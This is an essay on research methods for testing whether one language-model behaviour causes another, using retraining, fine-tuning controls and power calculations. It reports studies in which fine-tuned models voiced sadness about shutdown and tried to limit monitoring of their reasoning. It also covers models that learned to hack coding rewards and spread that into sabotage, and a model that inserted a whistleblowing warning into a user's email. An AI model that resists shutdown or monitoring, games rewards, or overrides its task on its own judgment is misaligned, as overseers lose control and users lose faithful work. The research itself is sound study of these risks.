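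The training data explains the first rise well. The imitation and preference stages share 6,735 safety prompts. On these prompts, remarks about testing appeared in 21% of the answers the model learned to imitate, 8% of the preferred answers in the preference data, and 1.6% of the rejected ones. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* suggests that the remarks then became rarer because the preferred answers contained them less often than the imitated answers did.

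That explanation is doubtful, because preference learning rewards what distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of preferred and rejected answers with a remark, $q_0$ the model's rate before this stage and $q$ its rate afterwards. In a simplified case, where the remark is the only thing the model can change and it occurs independently in the two answers, the standard method (direct preference optimisation) leads to

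$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}+\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\right),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. With $a=8\%$ and $b=1.6\%$, the rate should go up wherever it started. If it really fell, some other feature of the preferred answers was probably responsible. Someone who had only searched the data would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

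The clearest comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. They share their pretraining, example answers, preference data and reinforcement-learning data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 made roughly twice as many remarks about testing. Since the rest of the training was the same, the extra weeks must have caused the increase. The comparison doesn't show which tasks or rewards were responsible, or whether a second run would have the same result.

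If disclaimers and essays on minds both doubled between two such models, the extra training would be a cause of both increases. But the training might have changed only which topics the model chose, and the choice of topic might then have produced the disclaimers. Assigning topics to both models would help test this. If the training changed only the choice of topic, the disclaimer rate for each assigned topic should be the same before and after the extra training.

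Comparisons between a pretrained model and its finished version are coarser. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compares 67 such pairs on a questionnaire. Post-training led the models to describe themselves in warm terms, but its average effect on a second dimension of self-description was close to zero. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) objects that researchers can't see a behaviour appear by comparing separate checkpoints, as they could by following a single training run from start to finish.

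### Retraining without the suspected data

Removing the suspected data and training again is the strongest test of whether it caused both behaviours. Tülu 3's post-training data includes CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers reject the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

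Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of these rejections, and with different numbers of added examples that accept a true claim. Fewer rejections and more acceptances each made the model less likely to deny true claims. All the versions kept the useful behaviour, rejecting over 90% of false claims. The 250 examples are about 0.03% of the data, so the source of a behaviour can be a very small part of the data.

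Only removing examples gives evidence about where the habit came from, because adding correct examples could suppress it whatever its source.

In a second set of runs, Murray and colleagues also left out the rest of CoCoNot, and the model contradicted true claims less often overall. They suggest that the datasets interact, but the lower rate could also mean that each dataset contributes to it independently. If the datasets interact, the effect of the 250 examples should depend on whether the rest of CoCoNot is present.

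Their experiment on the sentence "I hope it is correct" is even closer to ideal. The pattern covers more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of answers to two-part mathematics problems included the sentence. They varied the number of these examples and added copies with only the sentence deleted. Models whose post-training data lacked the sentence never wrote it, so pretraining alone was not enough to produce it. Models trained on more copies without the sentence wrote it less often. The copies kept the same problems and solutions, so a loss of mathematics practice can't explain the change.

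For the disclaimers, a researcher could remove a suspected batch and, in a control run, an equally large batch of similar answers without the pairing. In the invented example, 40% of prompts contain the cue. The possible results include these:

| Result of removing the batch | Texts on minds | Disclaimers | Gap between topics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 40% | 36% | 40 points |
| The batch had tied both behaviours to the cue | 8% | 16% | 0 |
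| The batch had tied only disclaimers to the cue | 40% | 16% | 0 |
| The batch had taught only the topic, which causes disclaimers | 8% | 23% | 40 points |

Both behaviours become rarer in the second and fourth rows, so a fall in both doesn't establish a common training cause. The gap between topics is more informative, because it disappears if only the cue linked the behaviours but remains if the topic itself leads to disclaimers. It could also remain if a disposition links them and the removal only made that disposition rarer.

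Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. Suppose the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between one run with the batch and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a 10-point drop could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 5 points. Sampling more rollouts from the same two models wouldn't reduce the variation between seeds.

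Later training stages also matter, and Murray and colleagues' removal experiments did not include the full reinforcement-learning stage. In the released checkpoints of Tülu 3, habits from the imitation stage generally survived later training, but some grew and others shrank, without a clear pattern. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) takes an altered model and its control through all three post-training stages with matching commands, and an experiment on disclaimers could do the same.

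### When the source stays hidden

Outsiders have neither the training data nor the intermediate checkpoints for most commercial models. Full retraining is expensive even with both. *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* puts the cost of Olmo 3 at about $2.75 million, so ten full runs would cost over $27 million. Removing post-training data is much cheaper, and removing a batch from late in pretraining only requires restarting from the last checkpoint before it.

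A null result from removing one batch of training data is hard to interpret if several batches can each produce the behaviour. Stories about thinking machines might be enough to link the cue to disclaimers, and so might the example answers. Removing only one of them would then change little, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Removing them together as well as separately would show that either one is enough.

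Pretrained models are also hard to study with multiple-choice questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), they picked the first option listed in at least 94.9% of questions, so their answers are not evidence of their values. Letting them continue neutral fragments of text, as Kwon and Zou did, is a better way to find out which topics they favour.

It is risky to call a preference "emergent" without such a comparison. Wang and colleagues use the word for preferences that training objectives don't easily explain, such as a preference for short versions of tedious tasks. They acknowledge that they can't test which preferences come from pretraining without pretrained models, but at least one of their 20 models, Llama 3.1 8B, has a public pretrained version, from which Tülu 3 was also made. Nobody set out to teach Tülu 3 that Franklin didn't invent the lightning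 rod, and a preference can likewise have an ordinary source in the data even if it isn't part of any training objective.

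## Training one behaviour and watching the other

A researcher can add training data instead of removing it. They fine-tune a finished model (train it further) on examples of only one behaviour, then test whether the other behaviour changes too. A few hundred examples can be enough, so this takes far less computation than training a model again from the start.

### What fine-tuning can identify

In the invented example, the researcher writes several hundred answers to questions about cookery, travel and tax, and adds a disclaimer about being an AI to each. None of them mentions minds. One copy of the model trains on these answers and a second copy trains on the same answers without the disclaimers. Both copies then write about anything they like. With $T=1$ for a text on minds, $d_1$ for the data with disclaimers and $d_0$ for the control data, the comparison estimates

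$$\Delta=P(T=1\mid do(\text{data}=d_1))-P(T=1\mid do(\text{data}=d_0)).$$

The control copy matters because fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to disclaimers. For example, training on several hundred short answers might make it terser or weaken habits from its earlier training.

The researcher decides which copy is trained on the disclaimers, so self-selection can't explain a difference between the two copies. If the difference persists across several training runs, the disclaimers in the training data caused the increase in texts about minds. This doesn't show that a disclaimer in a text leads the model to write about minds in that text. Unlike planting a sentence in a text, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which may affect more than the behaviour in the examples.

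Suppose that disclaimers rise from 36% to 56% of the freely chosen texts. Three invented models would then give these results:

| What the training changed | Texts on minds | Texts on minds if every disclaimer is blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the disclaimers, which lead to the topic | 48% | 25% |
| A reflective manner, which leads to both | 72% | 72% |
| Only the disclaimers, which don't affect the topic | 40% | 40% |

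The first row uses the earlier version of the example, in which the disclaimer comes first and two thirds of the texts with a disclaimer are about minds, compared with a quarter of the others. The second row uses the self-selection version. For disclaimers to reach 56% in that version, reflective openings have to double from 40% to 80% of texts, which also increases the share of texts about minds. The largest rise in that share therefore comes from a version in which disclaimers have no effect on the topic.

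Blocking the disclaimers when testing the fine-tuned model, as in the last column, separates the first two rows, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned a belief. "As an AI, I have no experiences of my own" is a claim about the writer, and the model may infer other things from it, including what such a writer would find interesting. The belief would be in the weights, so it could affect the topic even in a text without a disclaimer.

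As a second control, the researcher could fine-tune another copy on equally cautious sentences with different content, such as "I'm not a lawyer, so please check this with one". If texts about minds become more common in both copies, a general cautious manner is the more likely explanation. If they become more common only in the copy trained on AI disclaimers, the content of those disclaimers probably matters.

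### Training a model to claim consciousness

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious or having feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which it says it is conscious and has emotions, but still describes itself as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that don't appear in the training examples.

The model's answers changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its thoughts. After fine-tuning, it sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original had not done. Its answers also included claims that AI systems deserve moral consideration and that it disliked having its reasoning monitored. Its answers about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and about wanting a physical body did not clearly change.

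Some tests involved actions. When a simulated colleague invited the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, the model sometimes openly added clauses to limit the monitoring. The researchers never saw it subvert a task, and they describe it as still largely aligned.

The researchers also trained several controls. One model learned to say that it was running on a toaster, and according to one of the researchers, it didn't behave significantly differently from the original. So it's unlikely that training the model to make just any strange claim about itself would have produced the new preferences. Another learned to say, in equally short answers, that it was *not* conscious, which controls for the format and the subject. A third learned to claim that it was a conscious human. It behaved somewhat differently from the model that claimed to be a conscious AI,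 which is some evidence that the latter wasn't simply imitating people.

A reader of the paper suggested that training a model to report on itself in one setting may make it more likely to report related things, such as a wish not to be shut down. The toaster control doesn't test this suggestion, because running on a toaster isn't an inner state. A better control might be a model trained to report trivial likes and dislikes, such as a fondness for prime numbers, with no mention of consciousness.

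Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less. In the tests with a simulated colleague, the same reader saw almost no effect on DeepSeek's attitude to most kinds of safety research, except for being deceived during evaluations. The link may therefore be unusually strong in GPT-4.1.

The researchers also gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told it to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally moved in the same directions as before, but much further. No weights changed, so the model must already have been able to go from claiming to be conscious to expressing these preferences. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model was only playing a part. The effects may have been larger with the prompt because an instruction to act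 conscious invites a performance.

Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 scored much like the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several preferences without that fine-tuning, although they express uncertainty about being conscious rather than claiming to be. This comparison is weak evidence about causes, since Anthropic's training may have produced both the uncertainty and the preferences.

### Whether the model already held these views

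In the discussion of *Consciousness Cluster*, one reader objected that the model's values had hardly changed. On this view, GPT-4.1 already had opinions about how people should treat a conscious AI, and it applied them to itself once it was trained to see itself as conscious.

To test this, the reader asked the original GPT-4.1 to rate 20 statements, based on the 20 preferences, about a hypothetical conscious AI. It rated granting the AI moral consideration +5, giving it more autonomy +4, permanently deleting its weights −4, and using it purely as a tool −5. The ratings correlated with the published results at 0.77.

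The correlation is strong, but the test used only one prompt and one answer. If we treat the 20 statements as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.90. Some items also fit badly. GPT-4.1 rated monitoring an AI's reasoning only −2 and reading its internal activations −1, yet the shift on privacy of thought was among the strongest after fine-tuning. Red-teaming fits better, with a rating of 0 and no clear shift.

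One of the researchers replied that most of the preferences were what they would expect, but that models differ. Claude Opus 4.0's answers contain less about wanting autonomy than those of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The reader answered that Claude's ratings of the hypothetical AI had also differed somewhat. If the objection is right, each model's ratings should predict its own shifts better than another model's. A stricter test would first use documents about other systems to teach a model that conscious AIs don't mind being shut down. Training it to claim consciousness should then produce less sadness about shutdown, or none.

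I find the objection largely convincing as an account of how the preferences arise. The link is still causal, since teaching the model one claim changed its answers to other questions. But the objection favours a belief over a general change of temperament as the explanation. We could test whether the claim has to appear in the text by asking the fine-tuned model about shutdown and resampling any sentence in which it says that it is conscious. If the model still expresses sadness, the written claim isn't causing it.

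### Doubts about the measurements

The reader who raised the question of self-reports also doubted the error bars. Fine-tuned models vary between training runs, and conversations with a simulated colleague vary even with the same model. The reader wanted repeated tests of every model, including the original, and didn't see how six observations could support a 95% interval.

Six observations can support a 95% confidence interval if the results are roughly normal, but the interval is wide, at about 2.6 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual 2. If each observation is a single test of a separately trained model, the spread between them already includes variation from both training and testing. Every comparison uses the original model's score, so the result should include the uncertainty in that score.

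Such wide generalisation doesn't seem to require training a model on text unlike its own. The earlier training answers didn't sound like anything an AI would say, which might have explained the shifts. But when one of the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers it had written itself, with the same number of examples and the same settings, the shifts became stronger.

The reason for the increase is less clear. The model's own answers were longer and contained more about consciousness and emotion, so the copy trained on them had more relevant text to learn from. Such answers can also mention the preferences being tested. The researcher had warned earlier that a training answer like "I feel angry when I am shut down" would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Anyone repeating this run should check the answers for mentions of these preferences and match their length.

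Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used a different control for the side effects of training. They rewarded five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and trained a second copy of each with the reward reversed. Training should do similar general damage to both copies, so subtracting one copy's score from the other's should leave the effect of the content being rewarded or penalised. They did this with five random seeds per model, for 50 training runs in all.

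Most differences were small. All five models scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower than their twins on a test of truthfulness, and gave slightly more correct answers on a test where users sometimes push a wrong answer. But the reversed twin isn't a neutral baseline, so a difference could come from either model. When asked whether the end of its existence made it anxious, one reversed twin replied that as an AI it had no consciousness or emotions. The training questions also covered self-preservation and fear of death, so Ishikawa and colleagues, unlike Chua and colleagues, couldn't test whether those attitudes follow from claims to have feelings.

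### Running the experiment backwards

In the same discussion, one of the researchers behind the consciousness experiment proposed the reverse experiment, which would train a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and then ask it whether it is conscious. If the two behaviours are linked only because being conscious is a reason to want privacy, training a model to say it is conscious might make it want privacy, but the reverse training might not make it say it is conscious. If both behaviours belong to a single character that the model can play, training either one should bring out the other.

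The result would be harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose, in another invented example, that only 5% of the characters a model can play claim to be conscious. Of these, 90% object to monitoring, compared with 30% of the rest, so 33% object overall. Training the model to claim consciousness should then raise objections from 33% to 90%. Training it to object should raise claims of consciousness only from 5% to

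$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.3}\approx14\%.$$

The effect is 57 points in one direction and 9 in the other, although the same inference about character produces both. A weak result in the reverse experiment would therefore be poor evidence that the link runs only one way. It would help to first measure how often each behaviour occurs alone and how often the two occur together.

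### Reward hacking and permission

The second case concerns reward hacking, which developers worry about more. A model hacks a reward when it earns it without doing what the task was for, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In *Natural emergent misalignment* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to hack its coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, including by sabotage, although the training had rewarded only the hacking. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow behaviour to many others emergent misalignment.

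The link became much weaker when the training prompts told the model that hacking was acceptable. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction in emergent misalignment at 75 to 90%. This figure is for misalignment in general, so sabotage alone may have fallen by more or less.

The effect of permission is evidence that writing hacked code is not enough by itself to lead to sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model learned in pretraining to associate hacking with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks this association. Similarly, a person who cheats is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but a person who exploits a loophole on request may be perfectly honest.

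A model in reinforcement learning writes its own hacks, so permission might also change which hacks it learns. Fine-tuning on fixed examples avoids this problem. In an earlier experiment that Dubiński and colleagues revisit, models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for became broadly misaligned. Other models were trained on the same code, but the users in their examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Those models were not misaligned in the standard tests.

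In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied the method in four settings with fixed training examples. During training, they added a prompt that asked for the unwanted behaviour, and they removed it afterwards. The models learned less of that behaviour and kept most of the skill that the examples also taught. The researchers attribute this to reduced pressure on the model to change, rather than to its character. If the prompt already makes the model hack, the model has little more to learn about hacking from the examples. Consistent with this, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training tended to give better protection, though the correlation was noisy.

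On either account, the prompt's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found evidence for this using a prompt that made sense only to a model that knew a certain made-up fact. The prompt gave no protection until they had taught the model that fact. Its wording was the same before and after, so the wording alone can't explain the protection.

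### Habits tied to the training prompt

Some of these results may have another explanation. An inoculated model sees the same sentence in every training example and is then tested without it, so it may have learned the bad behaviour in full, but only for prompts that contain the sentence. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Any fixed sentence could have this effect, whatever it means.

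Suppose 20% of a model's answers are misaligned after ordinary training, 12% after training with an irrelevant sentence added to every prompt, and 4% after training with a sentence that permits hacking added instead. The test prompts include neither sentence. The permission sentence lowers misalignment by 16 percentage points and the irrelevant one lowers it by 8, so only 8 of the 16 points depend on what the permission sentence says.

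Riché and Warncke added irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, to seven experiments modelled on earlier work. These prompts suppressed some of the trained traits in five of the experiments, occasionally as much as inoculation did. In another, where a model learned to write in Spanish and in capitals, they made the traits spread more. The remaining experiment was inconclusive. Inoculation prompts often also suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. For example, a model trained on playful answers in French, with a prompt asking for playfulness, lost much of its French along with its playfulness.

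They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. If only the prompt's meaning mattered, the protection should have survived, but most or all of it disappeared in the experiments on insecure code and reward hacking. They point out that varied wording may also slow down genuine inoculation, so the loss doesn't measure conditionalisation exactly. The models were fairly small, and each result comes from one training run. They think inoculation is mainly genuine when it works well, and that conditionalisation accounts for a share that varies from one experiment to another.

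In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues likewise trace both the hidden triggers and the loss of wanted traits to using one inoculation prompt on all the examples.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the missing behaviour by making the test prompts resemble the training prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for legitimate purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers even with the note, so the note alone didn't cause the misalignment. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

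The triggers didn't always share the meaning of the training prompt. After inoculation with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called them "maximally truth-seeking", while the original model and the secure-code models did not. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt asked for an unexpected character in roleplay, and an instruction *never* to adopt one could bring back the behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

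Later work is consistent with this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour also produce activations closer to those of the training prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every cue that resembled the training prompt raised misalignment after the model was fine-tuned on risky advice. Before the fine-tuning, misalignment was equally low with and without the cues.

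A standard test can therefore make a link look weaker than it is. In the consciousness experiment, conditionalisation can't easily explain why GPT-4.1's preferences shifted on questions unlike its training examples. But it might explain why Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted less, if their new preferences appear mostly in prompts that look like the training questions. This would be easy to test with such prompts.

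### How much of the effect survives a placebo

If inoculation only tied misalignment to the training prompt, a meaningless prompt should protect a model equally well, and restoring the training prompt at test time should undo the protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests both predictions on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. They protected the models better than placebo prompts did, and some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. Wichers and colleagues also found that irrelevant changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect than asking for the unwanted behaviour.

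The placebo results are good evidence that the prompt's meaning contributes. They only partly answer Riché and Warncke, because the protection was weaker with the prompt present and irrelevant prompts did about as well in a few of the seven experiments.

It is uncertain whether the same holds for Anthropic's reward hacking because, unlike in most of these experiments, the model learned from its own outputs and reasoned before it answered. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately in models trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they put the inoculation prompt back, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own outputs and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the basic version and 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. The reasoning explains only part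 of that drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the model trained on the same examples with the reasoning deleted.

Both features seem to help without removing the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues' main result comes from tests without the inoculation prompt. To study the link between hacking and sabotage, it would be most useful to train another model with an irrelevant sentence in place of the one that permits hacking, and to test both models with their training prompts restored. The original model should get the same prompts, because the permission may cause some misbehaviour by itself.

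## Planning a study that can tell the explanations apart

No single design separates all three explanations for the disclaimers. In simple cases, combining two of the easiest designs can separate them, so it makes sense to run those first and the others only if the answer is still unclear.

### The order of the tests

Running one fixed prompt many times requires only the rollouts. A second judge can then score the same texts, with any disclaimers deleted before it scores the topic. Using the first judge again is a poor substitute, because a judge that misreads a text once tends to misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven judge models each mark the same answers ten times. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten marks from one judge carried only as much information as 1.07 to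 1.81 independent marks.

The next step is to assign the topic at random. This adds an instruction to the prompt, so the study also needs a control prompt with a neutral instruction of the same length. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, show what can go wrong without one. They measured biases such as over-optimistic planning in eight models after no earlier message, a neutral message or a biased message. In GPT-4o, the average bias score was 0.019 higher after the neutral message than after no message, and 0.020 lower after the biased message than after the neutral one. Comparing the biased message only with no message would have shown almost no effect.

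Overwriting the topic requires a model that will continue a text from any point. Varying who is responsible for the words takes little computation, but the prompts need careful writing. Steering requires access to the model's weights, and comparing training stages requires saved checkpoints. Retraining usually takes far more computation than all the other tests.

### What each explanation predicts

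The table uses the three invented mechanisms from earlier: the topic causes disclaimers, a reflective manner leads to both the topic and the disclaimers, or a cue in some prompts triggers both. Each test starts from the original 40-point gap. Except in the steering row, each number is the percentage-point gap in disclaimer rates between texts on minds and other texts. A dagger marks a result that at least two explanations predict.

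| Test | Influence | Self-selection | Common training cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fix the prompt | 40† | 40† | 0 |
| Change the judge | 40† | 40† | 40† |
| Assign the topic in the prompt | 40 | 0† | 0† |
| Overwrite the topic after the opening | 40 | 0† | 0† |
| Plant the topic first, as the writer's choice / as compulsory | 40† / 40 | 40† / 0† | 0 / 0† |
| Steer towards a reflective manner with the topic fixed (change in disclaimers) | 0† | +10 | 0† |
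| Compare checkpoints before / after the suspected data | 40† / 40† | 40† / 40† | 0 / 40† |
| Retrain without the suspected data | 40† | 40† | 0 |

Fixing the prompt and assigning the topic are enough to identify the mechanism if only one is at work. A gap that remains in both tests points to influence. If the gap remains with a fixed prompt but disappears when the researcher assigns the topic, self-selection is more likely. If it disappears once the prompt is fixed, it must have come from differences between prompts, such as the cue.

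If a gap remains when the prompt is fixed but disappears when the researcher assigns the topic, self-selection could explain it, but so could a disclaimer that came first and led to the topic, or a training cue in the model's own opening sentence. The researcher should therefore also insert and remove disclaimers, and would need steering or retraining to distinguish a single disposition from two learned habits.

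A gap that remains when topics are assigned can also mean that the model took the topic as a clue about the writer, which is why the row on planted topics lists 40 and 0 for self-selection. If so, the gap should be much smaller when the prompt makes clear that the topic is compulsory.

Real results will often fall between the predictions in the columns, as in the earlier trial, where 15 of the 40 points remained after assignment. The last two rows also assume that the suspected data only tied the behaviours to the cue. If the model also learned from that data that essays on minds need disclaimers, removing the data would close the gap even if influence were the explanation.

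### What each level of access allows

With access only to outputs, a researcher can fix the prompt, change the judge, assign the topic and say who chose it. These steps can show whether an instruction to write about minds changes how often disclaimers appear. If the instruction makes no difference, the original gap could still come from hidden reasoning or from text the provider adds to the prompt. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends a programming interface over a chat website because it lets the researcher fix the model version and settings. Lin also warns that some research software stores replies and returns the same one when a prompt is repeated. A thousand rollouts could then contain far fewer than a thousand different draws.

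Visible reasoning shows where the model chooses a topic and how it interprets the instructions. It is a good source of hypotheses, but it may omit what influenced the model. To test a hypothesis about a particular sentence in the reasoning, the researcher must be able to edit the reasoning and have the model continue from there, which many services don't allow.

Open weights remove most of these obstacles. The researcher knows the whole prompt, can continue from any point, can read the probability of each topic and can steer or fine-tune the model. Experiments with this access can show what links the behaviours now. To find out where the link came from, the researcher also needs the training data, preferably with checkpoints and enough computing power to retrain the model. The data alone shows only how often the two behaviours occur together.

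### How many rollouts

Suppose the researcher wants to be able to tell a disclaimer rate of 30% from one of 40%. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a difference that is real. The standard formula for the number of independent rollouts in each arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6\big]}{(0.4-0.3)^2}\approx353.$$

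Rollouts from the same prompt are usually more alike than rollouts from different prompts. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. With $m$ rollouts per prompt, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect, which Zhang and Martinez also use for repeated marks from a judge:

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+9\times0.2=2.8.$$

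With ten rollouts per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, each arm needs about 990 rollouts, from 99 prompts. The correlation could easily be higher. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for whether AI agents answered questions correctly. The correlation for disclaimers may differ, but at 0.5 each arm would need about 1,940 rollouts. A small pilot is the best way to estimate it.

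For a fixed budget, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using more prompts with fewer rollouts each. With three rollouts per prompt instead of ten, the invented study needs about 494 rollouts per arm. Using one per prompt would reduce that number further, but the researcher couldn't then calculate the gap within each prompt, which is the first test in the plan.

These figures assume that the two arms use different prompts. If both arms use the same prompts with only the topic changed, differences between prompts largely cancel out. The requirement then falls to roughly $353\times(1-0.2)\approx280$ per arm, provided the topic has about the same effect on every prompt. Reusing the prompts is well worth the effort, since 280 is less than a third of 990.

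Lin calls the error of treating repeated responses as independent participants pseudoreplication. A study of one prompt doesn't need the correction, but its result applies only to that prompt. Ten thousand rollouts of "write about anything you like" give a very precise answer for that prompt but don't show how much the answer would change with another.

### When the expected result is zero

If self-selection explains the gap, the gap should disappear once the researcher assigns the topics. But a gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the topic has no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a real effect can produce the same result when there is too little data.

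An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, say 5 points either way, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject an effect of +5 or more and the other to reject an effect of −5 or less. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

The 353 rollouts per arm from the earlier calculation are too few for this. If disclaimers appear in exactly 36% of texts in both arms, the 90% interval still extends about 6 points either side of zero, so even a perfect match wouldn't establish equivalence. For an 80% chance of success when the true gap is zero, each arm needs

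$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times2\times0.36\times0.64}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}580$$

independent rollouts, before any design effect. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28, but this gives a power of only about 60%, because both one-sided tests have to succeed.

The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, after getting an interval from −4 to +7, they can decide that 8 points is negligible. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. A researcher who didn't set a margin can still report which effects the interval excludes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results "exclusion bounds", to avoid presenting them as evidence of equivalence.

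The margin should depend on the research question. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens muscle. If a fall of about 0.3 in pH would be needed to explain the weakness, a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to reject acidity as a sufficient explanation. For the disclaimers, the 5-point margin is an eighth of the original gap. A developer who plans to cut disclaimers by assigning topics might instead base the margin on the smallest reduction that would justify the change.

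With enough data, a gap can be statistically significant yet practically equivalent to zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses equivalence tests partly because, with more than 11,000 trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. A 2-point gap in a very large study of disclaimers would be real, but something else would have to explain the other 38 points.

### A case with several causes

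In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated why models misbehave or act unexpectedly. They call such investigation "model incrimination". In one scenario, Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, it finds a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which the researchers count as whistleblowing. It never did so when they replaced the surveillance with something harmless.

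They then removed possible reasons one at a time. Whistleblowing fell to 35% when the review described surveillance of vehicles instead of people, which removed most of the ethical content. Stating that investors faced no risk reduced the rate to 54%, and an assurance that everything was legal reduced it to 56%. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference (59%). The rate fell to about 3% only when they combined several of these changes.

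The country turned out to matter after all. The review also says that the company describes its client vaguely to investors, which gives the model another reason to speak up. With the ethical and legal reasons already removed, the rates were:

| | Vague description mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Changing the country lowers the rate by 5 points if the vague description is still there and by 16 points if it isn't. The lower starting rate can't explain why the effect is so much larger than the original 6 points, because the odds of whistleblowing fell by about a fifth in the original scenario and by almost nine tenths in this one. It seems either reason can be enough for the model to act, so removing one changes little while the other remains.

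This means we can't give each cause a fixed share. The two changes together lower the rate from 18% to 3%, or 15 points. If we change the country first, the rate falls by 5 points, and changing the description lowers it by another 10. If we change the description first, the rate rises by 1 point, and changing the country then lowers it by 16. We could average the two orders, but the average would not predict the effect of either change on its own.

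Changing one factor at a time can miss what causes disclaimers. Suppose that either the topic of minds or a reflective opening is enough to raise the disclaimer rate from 20% to 60%, and having both raises it no further. In an essay on minds with a reflective opening, changing only the topic or only the opening would leave the rate at 60%. A researcher who tried each change separately would conclude that neither factor matters, though together they account for the whole 40-point increase.

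The remedy is to test all four combinations of topic and opening and report the rate for each. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects takes about 2,800 independent rollouts in total, compared with about 700 for a single 10-point effect. I would still test all four combinations for any pair of causes that could plausibly substitute for each other.

### Threats that remain

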